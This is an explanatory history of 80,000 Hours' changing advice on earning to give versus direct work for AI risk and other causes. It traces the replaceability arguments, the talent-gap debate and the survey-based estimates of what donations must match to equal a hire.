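# 80,000 Hours on earning to give for AI risk, 2011 to 2026

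## 2011 to 2014: the argument that donating does more than working for a charity

80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. William MacAskill, then a young philosopher at Oxford, and Benjamin Todd, a physics and philosophy student there, founded it in July 2011. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life. The charity grew out of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more and to choose effective charities. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, 80,000 Hours strongly emphasized earning to give in its early years and has emphasized it less since around 2015.

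Earning to give means taking a higher-paid job than one otherwise would in order to donate a large share of the income to effective organisations. The share is usually 20 to 50% of salary, according to *Earning to give*, 80,000 Hours' current page on the subject. The alternative is direct work, which means working on a problem oneself, for example as a researcher, campaigner or office manager.

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. People who worry about it also choose between working on the problem themselves and earning money elsewhere to pay somebody else to do so. The argument for paying somebody else was first made about bankers and aid workers.

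### The launch

MacAskill presented the new organisation on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme on 22 November 2011. In its announcement that day, 80,000 Hours (2011) advised readers who wanted to make a difference to become "an ethical banker". It argued that a banker's donations could pay for several charity workers. The banker could also switch donations to a better cause, whereas a charity worker's experience often would not transfer. And the ethical banker would take the place of an ordinary banker, who would probably have kept the money. For these reasons, the announcement said, the banker "might indirectly help ten times as many people" as an aid worker.

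At the time, this was called "professional philanthropy". In *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012), the blogger Jeff Kaufman traced the idea to a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik on why activists should consider making lots of money, and found a version in a 1996 book by the philosopher Peter Unger. Kaufman thought "professional philanthropy" was misleading and asked around for a clearer name, and Tomasik came up with "earning to give".

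MacAskill, then writing as Will Crouch, also made the case in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics. He argued that a banker could earn well over £6 million in a career and give away half. He wrote that more than 40 people had joined 80,000 Hours and that each could expect to save over 10,000 lives. Such estimates varied a lot. Six months later, Todd and a fellow member estimated that a moderately successful professional philanthropist who bought malaria nets would save a little over 2,000 lives.

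The radio presenter John Humphrys objected that by this logic everyone should become a banker and nobody should work for a charity. 80,000 Hours replied in its write-up of the interview, *Today Show* (2011), that it assumed "a more-or-less constant pool of aid workers". It said that charity jobs were extremely competitive and that a radio debate would not cause a labour shortage. This was a fair answer about aid work in 2011, but it relied on a factual assumption about one labour market, and most of what follows depends on that assumption.

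The campaign got attention, but its message came across as cruder than intended. Within a few months 80,000 Hours complained, in a post on policy careers, that its "Banker vs. Aid Worker" publicity had misled many people. It explained that the organisation did not rest on the single idea of earning more in order to donate, and that influence through policy or research counted too. In February 2013 MacAskill then published *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity* (2013) in the business magazine Quartz, under a headline with the advice to go and work on Wall Street. In the article he called earning to give simply "better" than charity work. Readers had some excuse for taking away the cruder message, because he put the caveat in a short companion post, Practical Ethics' *Wall St, Charity, and Saving the World* (2013). There he wrote that earning to give "certainly isn't the only way"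 to make a big difference and that 80,000 Hours did not recommend it as the only way.

80,000 Hours last updated its page on earning to give in 2012. In 2015, Practical Ethics' *If you want to do the most good* noted that the page carried a warning that it no longer fully reflected the organisation's views, and that MacAskill was calling the heavy early emphasis on earning to give a marketing strategy.

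### MacAskill's paper

MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, an academic article published online in June 2013 and in print in 2014, is the most careful statement of the argument. MacAskill asks which career a person has most reason to choose insofar as she wants to help others, and leaves aside what anyone is obliged to do.

MacAskill's example is Sophie, a successful but otherwise fairly typical graduate with two job offers. She could work as a doctor in the developing world for an average of $50,000 a year over her lifetime, or take a lucrative job with an expected average of $150,000, donate two thirds of it and live on the remaining $50,000. Her standard of living would be the same either way, so he compares the jobs by their effects on other people. He gives four arguments for the lucrative job.

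He calls the simplest one the financial discrepancy argument. Sophie's $100,000 a year pays for someone to do the charity job in her place and for one more charity worker.

The fungibility argument starts from the fact that money can go to almost any cause. A donor can pick the best charity she knows of, while a job-seeker is limited to the jobs on offer, which are unlikely to be at the best charity. MacAskill cites the Disease Control Priorities Project, a comparison of health programmes in poorer countries, for the claim that, with the same resources, the best programmes produce 60 times as much benefit as the median one. At that ratio, Sophie would do far more good as a donor than as an employee of the median health charity, even if she could give only half of what the charity would have paid her.

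Another argument for donating is uncertainty about which cause matters most. Over thirty years, new evidence and new moral arguments will probably change people's minds. A donor can easily redirect her gifts, but someone who has spent fifteen years in poverty relief will find it hard to move into green technology.

The replaceability argument gave the paper its title. It depends on counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' early post *Just what is making a difference* explains this with a car crash. A man shoves the paramedics aside and gives his injured mother first aid himself. He saves her life but damages her spine. Although he directly did something good, his counterfactual impact was the damaged spine, because the paramedics would have saved her without causing that injury.

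Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turns hers down, the charity will hire someone else, probably someone slightly worse at the job. If she would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, her counterfactual impact is one life a week. Someone else will also take the lucrative job if she turns it down, but that person will almost certainly not give away two thirds of the salary, so almost none of the good her donations do would have happened without her.

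The early writings differ on how much of a charity worker's good would happen anyway. 80,000 Hours' post put the difference most people would make in a conventional ethical career at "almost zero", the lives-per-week example implies a tenth, and MacAskill used a half for his overall estimate. The organisation later backed away from the argument. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd recalled that he had called its importance highly uncertain in his 2012 thesis.

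MacAskill concludes from the four arguments that it is typically better to earn and donate in a higher-paid but "morally innocuous" career than to work in the charity sector. He calls this the Weak Claim. A career is innocuous if there is no strong moral objection to it apart from its consequences. His suggestions include much of engineering, pharmacy, piloting, private medicine, actuarial work and entrepreneurship. His Strong Claim is that it is often better to donate from a "morally controversial" career than from an innocuous one that pays less. Controversial careers include work for petrochemical or arms companies and some kinds of financial trading.

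MacAskill also worries that the donor might burn out in a job she hates, or never get the lucrative job, perhaps because employers want a ruthlessness that altruists lack. Or rich colleagues might talk her out of her ideals, and she might keep the money. He suggests a supportive community, a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or even a legally binding deed. He thinks most people who are unsure could try a lucrative job for a year or two. He gives no figures for how often these problems occur, so it is hard to say how much they should lower the estimate.

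### Where the factor of 40 comes from

MacAskill holds that the arguments multiply. "Conservatively, I'd guess", he writes, a typical graduate could fund two charity workers. Each would work for a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. And half the good of her charity job would have happened without her. Write *w* for the number of workers funded, *e* for the ratio of cost-effectiveness between the two charities, and *s* for the share of the charity job's good that would happen anyway. The donor's impact as a multiple of the charity worker's is then

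*w* × *e* ÷ (1 − *s*) = 2 × 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 40

Dividing by a half is the same as doubling, so the sum is two times ten times two.

All three inputs are guesses, and the ten matters most. Removing it cuts the estimate from 40 to 4, while removing one of the twos cuts it to 20. MacAskill had made the same point in Quartz, where he called the differences between charities the most important consideration: it costs about $40,000 to train and provide a guide dog, and less than $25 to cure someone of trachoma, an infection that destroys sight.

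But the factor of ten comes mainly from comparing a donor who gives to an excellent charity with a worker who takes a job at an ordinary one, rather than from any difference between giving money and working. That comparison may be realistic for the average graduate applying for jobs. Someone who could get a job at one of the best charities should instead compare that job with a donation to the same charity, which removes the factor of ten. The remaining factor of 4 is still a strong argument for donating, but not an overwhelming one.

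The remaining 4 depends on Humphrys's point about the supply of workers. Suppose an excellent organisation has money in the bank but cannot find good enough people. If a suitable applicant turns down a job there, it stays empty and none of its good gets done, so *s* is zero and the multiple falls from 4 to 2. Her donation will not hire two people of her ability either, because the organisation cannot find even one. Once her money brings in less than one extra worker as good as she is, the multiple is below 1 and she does more good by taking the job. If the money sits in the bank, the multiple is zero, but an organisation can usually spend something on equipment, or raise salaries until more people apply. She could also give to another organisation that needs money, though if it is less effective then *e* is below 1.

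So the argument works only if money is scarce and good workers are plentiful. MacAskill believed this was true, and in Quartz he described the charitable sector as "people-rich but money-poor". In the paper he adds that his conclusions are "not universal truths", and that charity workers would still be needed if everyone followed them.

Todd and Sebastian Farquhar, a member of 80,000 Hours, debated Pete Mills, a left-wing critic, in The Oxford Left Review's *Issue 7* (May 2012). Mills charged that 80,000 Hours had one dominant answer for everybody, a career in banking. Todd and Farquhar replied that only half of the members were considering professional philanthropy. They argued that, other things being equal, paying for several campaigners is better than being one, but that if there are not enough equally skilled campaigners to fund, "it’s better to become the campaigner". In *Talent or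 Money?* (2013), Kaufman asked whether effective charities were short of funding or short of people to hire. He observed that the calculation is very different if someone's willingness to work for a charity gets it an extra person.

Nobody in these exchanges had data on which shortage prevailed. The founders' general impression of the charity job market was probably right for large aid organisations.

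### The hit man

The best early objection came in the first comment under MacAskill's launch-day post. Anthony Drinkwater jokingly asked whether he could join 80,000 Hours as a professional hit man. He wrote that he would easily make ten times what a banker makes and would donate half to only the very best causes, and that somebody else would do the work if he declined it. When others tried to defend banking as a profession, he explained that the post's arguments apply equally well to the hit man, so they cannot show that banking is an ethical career.

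MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, a principle that many critics of purely consequence-based ethics accept. It permits a person to cause harm as an unintended side-effect of pursuing a much greater good. If a banker's work harms others, she does not intend the harm and would avoid it if she could earn the same money another way. A hit man is paid to kill, so he has to intend his victim's death. Drinkwater objected that a drunk driver does not intend to harm anyone either. MacAskill replied that the drunk driver is not pursuing a much greater good.

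This does separate the hit man from the banker, but only by adding a rule about intentions that is not in the original three arguments. Drinkwater was therefore right that those arguments were not enough by themselves.

In the 2013 paper, MacAskill declines to defend "reprehensible" careers, such as those of hit men, drug dealers and concentration camp guards. He uses replaceability again, this time to argue that a worker does less harm than it seems. If Sophie refuses a job as a petrochemical engineer, someone else will take it and the company will emit at least as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people her donations help are better off. Trading in wheat is harder to defend, because her trades would hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. In that case, MacAskill argues, she should either do less harm than her replacement or do good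 that far outweighs the harm.

### The argument reaches AI risk

Most of the paper's examples concern global poverty, and none concern AI. But MacAskill describes the argument as "almost completely cause-neutral", meaning that it applies to nearly any problem one cares about, because money can pay for most things. He mentions animal suffering, climate change and anti-capitalism. A reader who thought AI was the most important problem could apply the argument to that too.

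80,000 Hours had readers interested in AI risk from the start. In 2011 someone announced the new site on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk was a regular subject, in a post titled *new website on careers for optimal philanthropy*. In a reply, someone writing for the 80,000 Hours team asked members for comments and criticisms because there seemed to be "a significant overlap of interests".

80,000 Hours published *High impact interview 1* in January 2012, the first in a planned series with people in promising careers. The interviewee was Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small organisation that wanted to make sure AI smarter than humans would be good for humanity. The interviewer asked whether someone keen to help, and equally likely to succeed either way, should go into professional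 philanthropy and donate, or train in the skills the institute needed.

Muehlhauser answered that "funding is our main limiting factor". He said that more organisations were working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future), but all were short of money, so jobs were hard to find. He thought that in most cases a skilled person could reduce the risk more by going into finance or software and donating than by working for one of them. Ideally, the institute would have a team of about nine mathematicians good enough to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher. The cost could be "as low as $5 million per year", which fifty donors could have covered by giving Sophie's figure of $100,000 each.

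This was one interviewee's opinion, and 80,000 Hours did not present it as its own finding. Muehlhauser ran an organisation that depended on donations, and elsewhere in the interview he urged readers to support it and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One stated purpose of the series was to hear from insiders why donors should pick their organisation. He may still have been right, because MacAskill's replaceability argument should hold for a handful of small institutes with few vacancies. But the interview contains no budget, no count of applicants and no comparison of what an extra dollar and an extra researcher would each have achieved.

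The factor of ten does not easily apply to AI risk. In global health it rests on measurements of what different programmes achieve. Muehlhauser said that existential risk has no equivalent of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health economists use to compare treatments. He named only two organisations as plausible candidates for support. Someone choosing between working at the Singularity Institute and donating to it would be helping the same organisation either way, so MacAskill's other figures would give a multiple of 4.

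Even that assumes money could hire the right people, and Muehlhauser was not sure it could. He gave "the possible non-existence" of nine such mathematicians as another limiting factor, and called them the institute's most important and most difficult hires. He said most young elite mathematicians had no idea that saving the world was a career option. He wanted them to get in touch, and did not tell them to go into finance.

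## 2015: why only a minority should earn to give

In 2012, when Muehlhauser said that funding was the main limit, $10 million would have covered his ideal research team for two years. In January 2015, the entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged that amount to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation, for a worldwide programme of research on keeping AI beneficial. That August, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the yearly budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. At that rate, Musk's pledge equalled about five years of the two institutes' combined spending.

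### The straw poll

MacAskill announced the change of view in July 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *Only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term*. He wanted to correct the belief that the organisation was mainly about earning to give, and said the share of people it thought should earn to give had fallen over time.

MacAskill polled the team about graduates of good universities who wanted to do good and were "open to pursuing any career path". He asked what share of them, as things then stood and "on the margin", ought to plan on earning to give over the "long term". He answered 15%, Todd 20%, Rob Wiblin 10% and Roman Duda 15%. MacAskill called it "just a straw poll" and not a definitive answer. The four estimates were also not independent, because the respondents were colleagues who talked to each other every day.

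The wording excludes many people. "Long term" leaves out anyone who takes a well-paid job for a few years to gain skills and contacts, which 80,000 Hours still often recommended. For graduates with no firm plans, its usual example was consulting, where they could donate while they learned. "Open to pursuing any career path" leaves out people who would only be happy in a lucrative profession. "On the margin" means the question was about the next few people to choose a career, given what everyone else was already doing.

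MacAskill's most relevant reason here is that important ideas generally seemed to get funded. Research into the responsible development of AI had been "an extremely niche area just a couple of years ago", but Musk and Open Philanthropy were now putting millions of dollars into it. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures planned to spend most of its several billion dollars over the next 30 to 40 years. MacAskill expected this to create a pressing need for people who could spend the money well.

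He credited some of this thinking to Ben Kuhn, who had compared foundations' staff numbers in *How important is marginal earning to give?* (2015). The Gates Foundation employed 1,200 people to help give its money away. Good Ventures had about ten staff and would need about 100 for a similar ratio of staff to money.

MacAskill also reported that effective altruist organisations generally found talent scarcer than money, and that some donors could already pay several salaries each. Many people want to do good only in ways that fit a career they already enjoy. They will earn to give whatever anyone advises, so a person who is willing to do anything should probably do something fewer people are willing to do. This last argument does not depend on Musk's donation. The others amount to a report that the charities MacAskill cared about were no longer "people-rich but money-poor", his 2013 description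 of the sector.

He cautioned that the answer depends heavily on the cause. Someone who thinks that cash transfers to very poor people are among the best uses of money should want more than 10% of people earning to give. The shortage of talent might also be temporary, because fields such as AI safety were still very small and could start new activities that would absorb much more funding. And although effective altruists might now rate earning to give too highly, he thought "far too few altruistic people" outside the movement considered it.

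In the same post, MacAskill called the early emphasis on earning to give a marketing strategy. After a discussion on Facebook, he clarified on 12 July that he meant the team had often used earning to give as its example and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to focus on it. He wrote that nobody had set out to mislead, but that he regretted how he had presented the idea, because he had not realised how memorable it would be or how often people would take it for the whole of 80,000 Hours.

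### Todd on replaceability

In the same month, Todd withdrew much of what 80,000 Hours had said about replaceability. He still accepted the basic point about counterfactual impact. But the replaceability argument shows only that a job's true impact is smaller than it looks, and people had been taking it to mean that the impact was close to zero. Some used it to dismiss the harm done by a dubious job, and others to dismiss the good done by a job at an excellent charity.

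Todd gave three reasons why a worker may be hard to replace. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, so the post stays empty. The top candidate may be much better than the next one, and organisations often say that hiring is very hard. Finally, the candidate who is not hired works somewhere else.

MacAskill's example of lives saved per week shows why this third reason matters. If Sophie saves ten lives a week at a charity where her replacement would have saved nine, she adds one life a week there. If the displaced candidate then saves nine lives a week at a second charity, where the next choice would have saved eight, Sophie's decision has added two lives a week in total. The second charity's next choice is then free to go to a third. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) had already criticised the simple comparison with one replacement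 for ignoring such chains.

Todd pointed out that most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid hurting someone even if the same harm would happen anyway. For example, it is still wrong to shoot a man just before a hit man does. Harmful work can also damage the worker's character and reputation. Todd partly agreed with the critics of 2011, conceding that 80,000 Hours had sometimes used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

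He did not think that the argument had stopped favouring earning to give, since a large donation is still harder to replace than a charity worker. But he now called it "a relatively weak argument" and listed four reasons he thought stronger:

- some people are unusually good at making money and should specialise in it
- donors can move their gifts to whatever is most pressing, which "could easily boost their expected value several fold"
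- there is good research on where money does most good
- high-earning jobs often build useful skills and connections.

Without replaceability, MacAskill's estimate would only have fallen from 40 to 20. The error probably did more damage to people's decisions. Todd worried that the organisation had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, "ironically, including at 80,000 Hours", and apologised for taking so long to correct it.

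### Talent gaps

In November 2015 Todd made the positive case for direct work in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent "would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that person's salary". Suppose a good AI safety researcher earns $100,000 a year. The field is talent-constrained if it would gain far more from another such researcher than from another $100,000. If it could quickly hire someone equally good with the money, the money would do about as much good and the field would not be talent-constrained.

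Todd suggested testing this by asking leaders how they would trade money against hires. 80,000 Hours had already asked four professors in biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an "especially good researcher". The lowest figure was around £100,000, and two named sums in the millions. He had no such figures for AI safety, and the organisation's surveys of leaders came later.

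Todd cited recent events as evidence. The Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had raised large academic grants and might not be able to fill all the posts. Musk had given his $10 million, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which Todd said was the amount it thought the remaining good proposals needed. He also knew of other major funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety researchers but did not think there were enough good ones. He thought higher salaries would not help much because the skills take many years to acquire and few people were interested.

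In a footnote, Todd explained why money might not solve the problem even with computer scientists available. A funder who hires someone indifferent to AI risk can hardly tell from day to day whether the research is going well, and the researcher may not be able to guess which questions the funder cares about. In practice, he argued, only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring, and there are few of them.

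The grant from Open Philanthropy is more ambiguous evidence than he allowed. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that the Future of Life Institute had picked 37 teams from almost 300 proposals. Open Philanthropy reported that Musk's money for this round came to about $6 million, and that with only this much the institute would have had to turn down a number of promising proposals. Open Philanthropy therefore gave $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund all the proposals the review panel thought strongest. The institute had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the tight budgets had helped to drive away some strong applicants from leading institutions. But it also found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's estimate had implied.

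For a few months in 2015, AI safety research was short of money, and another million dollars bought more of it. But one large funder noticed the gap and closed it before the winners were announced. That is a good argument against training for a career in finance to fill such gaps, and it supports Todd's more general claim that a funding gap, once identified, is easier to fill than a talent gap.

Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. Many people earning to give had only just started their careers, and he estimated that their total donations would rise about tenfold in the next couple of years. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion. To spend that over 40 years while earning a 5% return, it would have to grant well over $400 million a year, up from several tens of millions at the time. Todd knew of nothing that would increase the supply of direct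 workers nearly as fast. In 2021, he wrote in *Is effective altruism growing?* that the funding surplus was even larger than in 2015, but he attributed this to soaring asset prices and the new cryptocurrency exchange FTX, neither of which had been part of his forecast.

Todd's advice was "less earning to give and more direct work", with two exceptions. Cash transfers could still absorb huge sums, and groups campaigning against factory farming had plenty of volunteers but no money to hire them. He found the question of who should still earn to give difficult and offered "quick thoughts". The case was strong, he wrote, if several of these applied:

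- someone badly wants a career with little direct impact, such as architecture, but still wants to do good
- she is a really good fit for a very high-earning job, such as quantitative trading or founding a technology company
- she is extremely unsure which cause to support and wants to save the money and decide later
- business is the best place for her to build up skills and connections
- she will devote only part of her resources to helping others, and less than it takes to become an expert
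- she is a prominent advocate of earning to give, with press coverage about it
- she has already started down this path and it is going well.

Only the second of these is about unusually high earnings. Most of the others describe people for whom direct work is a bad option for some other reason, and who are very different from the ethical banker of 2011.

As an organisation, 80,000 Hours was more cautious about AI than Todd had been. In December 2015 it published *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*, a summary of a new career review, after speaking to leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. It found that some organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, had more trouble finding researchers than raising funds. It added that this was a recent development and that a shortage of money could return.

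### The case for 50 to 80%

Peter Hurford, an active member of the movement who now goes by Peter Wildeford, thought 15% was much too low. Wildeford (2015), in *a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, suggested about 50% for the movement as a whole, and perhaps as much as 80%, though he was not confident. He estimated this by asking how many donors it takes to fund one direct worker.

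Wildeford's highest estimate used the Against Malaria Foundation, which had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per worker. In one survey, the average person earning to give donated $9,500 a year. At that rate each worker would need 263 donors, so 99.6% of people should earn to give. His lowest estimate used a low figure of $40,000 per worker for GiveDirectly, a cash-transfer charity, and an optimistic $56,000 per donor. He reported the result as 29%, but those figures give one donor for every 1.4 workers, which is one person in 2.4, or about 42%.

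These examples say little about AI risk, because a research institute spends its money mainly on salaries. Wildeford saw this and did a separate calculation for organisations like MIRI. If a worker costs $50,000 a year and a donor gives $50,000, the movement needs one donor per worker, or 50%. If only 15% of people earned to give, he calculated, each would have to donate over $330,000. (Fifteen donors supporting 85 workers would in fact need about $283,000 each, which was still far more than people were giving.)

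Todd answered in the comments and again in his November post that GiveWell had picked the Against Malaria Foundation because it could use a lot of money and needed few people. Starting from that charity therefore made donors look scarce, while starting from the Future of Humanity Institute would lead to the opposite conclusion. Todd also thought the donation figures were far too low, since 80,000 Hours had surveyed people at the start of their careers, some of them still at college. He thought many could eventually earn over $1 million a year and give $100,000 to $500,000 of it. In a question thread on the EA Forum that year, he guessed that 10% might be the right share in the medium term, because each person in the highest-earning tenth could perhaps fund ten people.

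That reply relied on money nobody had yet earned. One donor would have to give $450,000 a year to support nine workers at $50,000 each, but the latest survey average was $16,500. Todd gave a better answer in the same comments when he pointed out that the money does not have to come from people earning to give. Good Ventures could pay many salaries, and civil servants and academics need no donors. Wildeford's ratio applies only if the movement must fund itself, but Musk and Open Philanthropy had just paid for 37 AI safety research teams between them.

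The strongest objection to Todd came from a commenter who recruited for MIRI. If MIRI looks for a world-class researcher at $50,000 a year and finds none, the commenter asked, is it short of talent or money? By then MIRI paid more than that, but far less than industry. It had more trouble finding excellent mathematicians than raising funds. But with reliable funding it could have brought in more talent by running seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, hiring researchers to recruit full-time and creating posts for visiting professors. Todd agreed that many things are short of both talent and money.

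This exposes a weakness in the definition. Because it compares a worker with funding equal to her salary, an organisation that pays badly will tend to look talent-constrained, even if part of its trouble is that it cannot afford to pay well. Todd argued in its defence that higher pay would not produce AI safety researchers for years. He was probably right about the next year or two, but a five-year training programme also needs funding.

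Some of the disagreement came from how the question was framed. A reply that appears to be MacAskill's explained that the poll had deliberately set aside early-career jobs and people's psychological preferences, and that the team would probably have answered more than 15% for the whole community. Wildeford replied that he had known they would partly talk past each other, and that he suspected earning to give was becoming less valuable. Another commenter pointed out that Wildeford counted anyone who earned $60,000 and gave away 10% as earning to give, while 80,000 Hours probably had much larger donors in mind.

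### MacAskill warns against overcorrecting

A year later, MacAskill worried that people were taking the new advice too far. Writing for himself and not for 80,000 Hours in *Should you switch away from earning to give?* (MacAskill, 2016), he still thought 15% was about right, but said it had to be the people with the strongest comparative advantage in earning.

He explained the term with a hypothetical example. Jane can donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, while Joe can donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane is better at both, but she gives up eight papers for every $100,000 she donates, while Joe gives up six, so Joe should earn to give and Jane should do research. By the same reasoning, MacAskill thought that a person who could work on AI safety at an AI lab plausibly ought to do so even if they had a great job offer in quantitative trading. He thought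 traders without such an option should wait a year or two before switching.

Todd had two new pieces of evidence that the shift might already have gone far enough. Only 10% of attendees at EA Global, the movement's main conference, planned to earn to give as their long-term way to have an impact. Organisations there also told 80,000 Hours in an informal survey that they were only slightly more short of people than of money. Neither finding is strong. The conference attendees were a different group from the flexible graduates in the 2015 poll, and the 15% they fell short of was a guess by four people. The survey result is a bigger problem for Todd, because his definition required a worker to be worth much more than her salary.

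MacAskill also gave reasons why small donors might matter alongside a funder as rich as Open Philanthropy. They might disagree with it about how much funding a cause needs, or Open Philanthropy might change its mind. It might also overlook small projects, or refuse to cover more than a certain share of an organisation's budget, in which case each dollar from other donors would allow it to give more. Organisations could also learn to use more funding, for instance by paying closer to market rates. One commenter said his organisation was so short of funds that he would mostly earn to give for the foreseeable future, although he felt better suited to working there.

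MacAskill disclosed that he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which depended significantly on donations from effective altruists, including people earning to give. He thought it "very precarious" for the community to rely on one donor or a handful. He wrote that he would not be that surprised if, within a few years, he and his colleagues went back to stressing the shortage of money.

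## 2016 to 2022: weighing a donation against a hire

Todd's test for whether a field was talent-constrained required knowing how much money a worker was worth to the field, and in 2015 he had no figures for AI safety. 80,000 Hours tried to get some by asking leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would make up for losing a recent hire. It ran the survey in August 2017 and again in June 2018, mostly at a forum for such leaders in Oakland, California.

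### The two surveys

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports the first survey. Its 38 respondents included staff of MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and three people from 80,000 Hours. They had to imagine that a typical recent hire had been unavailable, to them or to anyone else, for another three years, and name the sum that would have compensated them. The second survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37 respondents and a nearly identical question. Senior hires were typically founders or directors of research or operations, while junior hires were people like research assistants, administrators and web developers.

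| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Median value of a senior hire for three years | $1 million | $3 million |
| Median value of a junior hire for three years | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| How talent-constrained (0 to 4) | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| How funding-constrained (0 to 4) | 1.2 | 1.5 |

80,000 Hours described the 2018 answers as very similar to those of 2017, although the senior median had tripled. With only 27 answers, a tenth of them at $20 million or more, the median can triple without much having changed. 80,000 Hours summarized the results more loosely, saying that leaders would usually forgo several hundred thousand dollars to get the right junior person three years earlier, and over $1 million for the right senior person.

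In 2017 it also asked how much more good the organisations would do over three years with double the funding, or with double the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. Only 18 people answered. Their answers averaged 28% for funding and 49% for applicants, with large organisations given more weight. The unweighted averages were much closer, at 36% and 48%.

All of this mixes AI organisations with groups working on animal welfare, poverty and the movement itself. In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked a question closer to AI risk, which was how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a particular job. The median was $2.5 million for a person able to do technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, and $1.43 million for an AI strategy researcher. Another row, also with a median of $2.5 million, is unlabelled, but its position suggests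 that it is for an AI-related job as a senior security official in the US government. The median for a researcher on catastrophic biological risks was $950,000.

These sums cover a new person's whole contribution, not just three years of it. Only 18 people answered, and they may have pictured different trade-offs. Someone who imagined Open Philanthropy cutting this year's AI grants to pay for the researcher would name a lower price than someone who imagined it cutting health grants thirty years from now.

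### The break-even donation

Suppose a woman has an offer of a senior job at an AI safety organisation, and could instead take a better-paid job and donate to the same organisation. If its leader agrees with the 2017 median, three years of her work are worth $1 million, so she would have to give

$1,000,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $333,000 a year

to do as much good. This is about twenty times the $16,500 that the average person earning to give had reported donating. It is also slightly too low, because leaders were pricing money received at once. The median organisation in 2017 valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later. At that rate, a donor who pays at the end of each year needs to give about $430,000. On the 2018 median she would need $1 million a year even without this adjustment. For a junior job the simple break-even is much lower, at about $83,000 a year on the 2017 median and $150,000 on that of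 2018.

Few jobs pay enough for donations to exceed the senior figure, but quantitative trading (trading on financial markets with algorithms) sometimes does. 80,000 Hours' *Trading in quantitative hedge funds (for earning to give)* estimates a new entrant's median lifetime earnings at $250,000 to $750,000 a year, with a mean of over $1 million. A trader who earned $500,000 and gave away half would do more than the junior hire but less than the senior one, while the few who earn several million could do more than either.

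This helps to explain why 80,000 Hours kept recommending trading while it steered most people towards direct work. Its 2018 article *These are the world's highest impact career paths* named ten "priority paths", very competitive careers in which the right person could do an especially large amount of good. AI policy and AI safety research headed the list, and earning to give in quantitative trading was ninth. Every other form of earning to give came under the last of five broader categories, "Otherwise, earn to give". 80,000 Hours also headhunted people for trading jobs.

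80,000 Hours still included earning to give as one of the five categories in *The highest-impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2021). It removed trading from its priority paths at some point between 2018 and December 2023. The later date comes from a prediction-market question, *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* (2024), which gives the eleven paths on the list since that month, none of them earning to give. 80,000 Hours now rates trading as "Sometimes recommended". In its review, *Earning to give in quantitative trading*, it still allows that an exceptionally good trader might do more good by trading than by working directly on a pressing problem.

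### Why an applicant cannot use the figure

The $333,000 figure applies to someone who would actually be that hire. The leaders were valuing colleagues they had already found, tested, trained and come to trust, and an applicant may never get that far. 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants. If an applicant has a 5% chance of getting the senior job, and failing produces nothing of value, aiming for it is worth about $17,000 a year in donations, almost exactly what the average person earning to give was already donating.

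Even a successful applicant may add much less value than the survey figure, because the organisation has to spend time training her and she may be replaceable in MacAskill's sense.

Applying makes sense even when the odds of being hired are low, because an application takes little effort and the applicant can keep earning and donating while she waits. But low odds are a good reason not to resign before getting an offer or spend years preparing for one employer. 80,000 Hours advised people to try small tests of their fit and keep a backup plan.

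### The puzzle of slow hiring

Commenters on the EA Forum argued that the figures didn't match how the organisations hired. If a junior employee was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, the organisations should have been hiring as fast as they could, but they hired gradually and turned away people who looked qualified.

The figures may have been wrong, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged several problems with them. Many respondents answered quickly and intuitively. In 2017 some answered one of the harder questions with 1/x when they meant x, and in 2018 respondents may have remembered the previous year's results. The question also did not ask them to consider other uses for the money. An organisation with more money than it can use will demand an enormous sum for losing anyone, and that sum mostly reflects how little it values additional money. 80,000 Hours later added a note that the precise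 numbers were not a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers.

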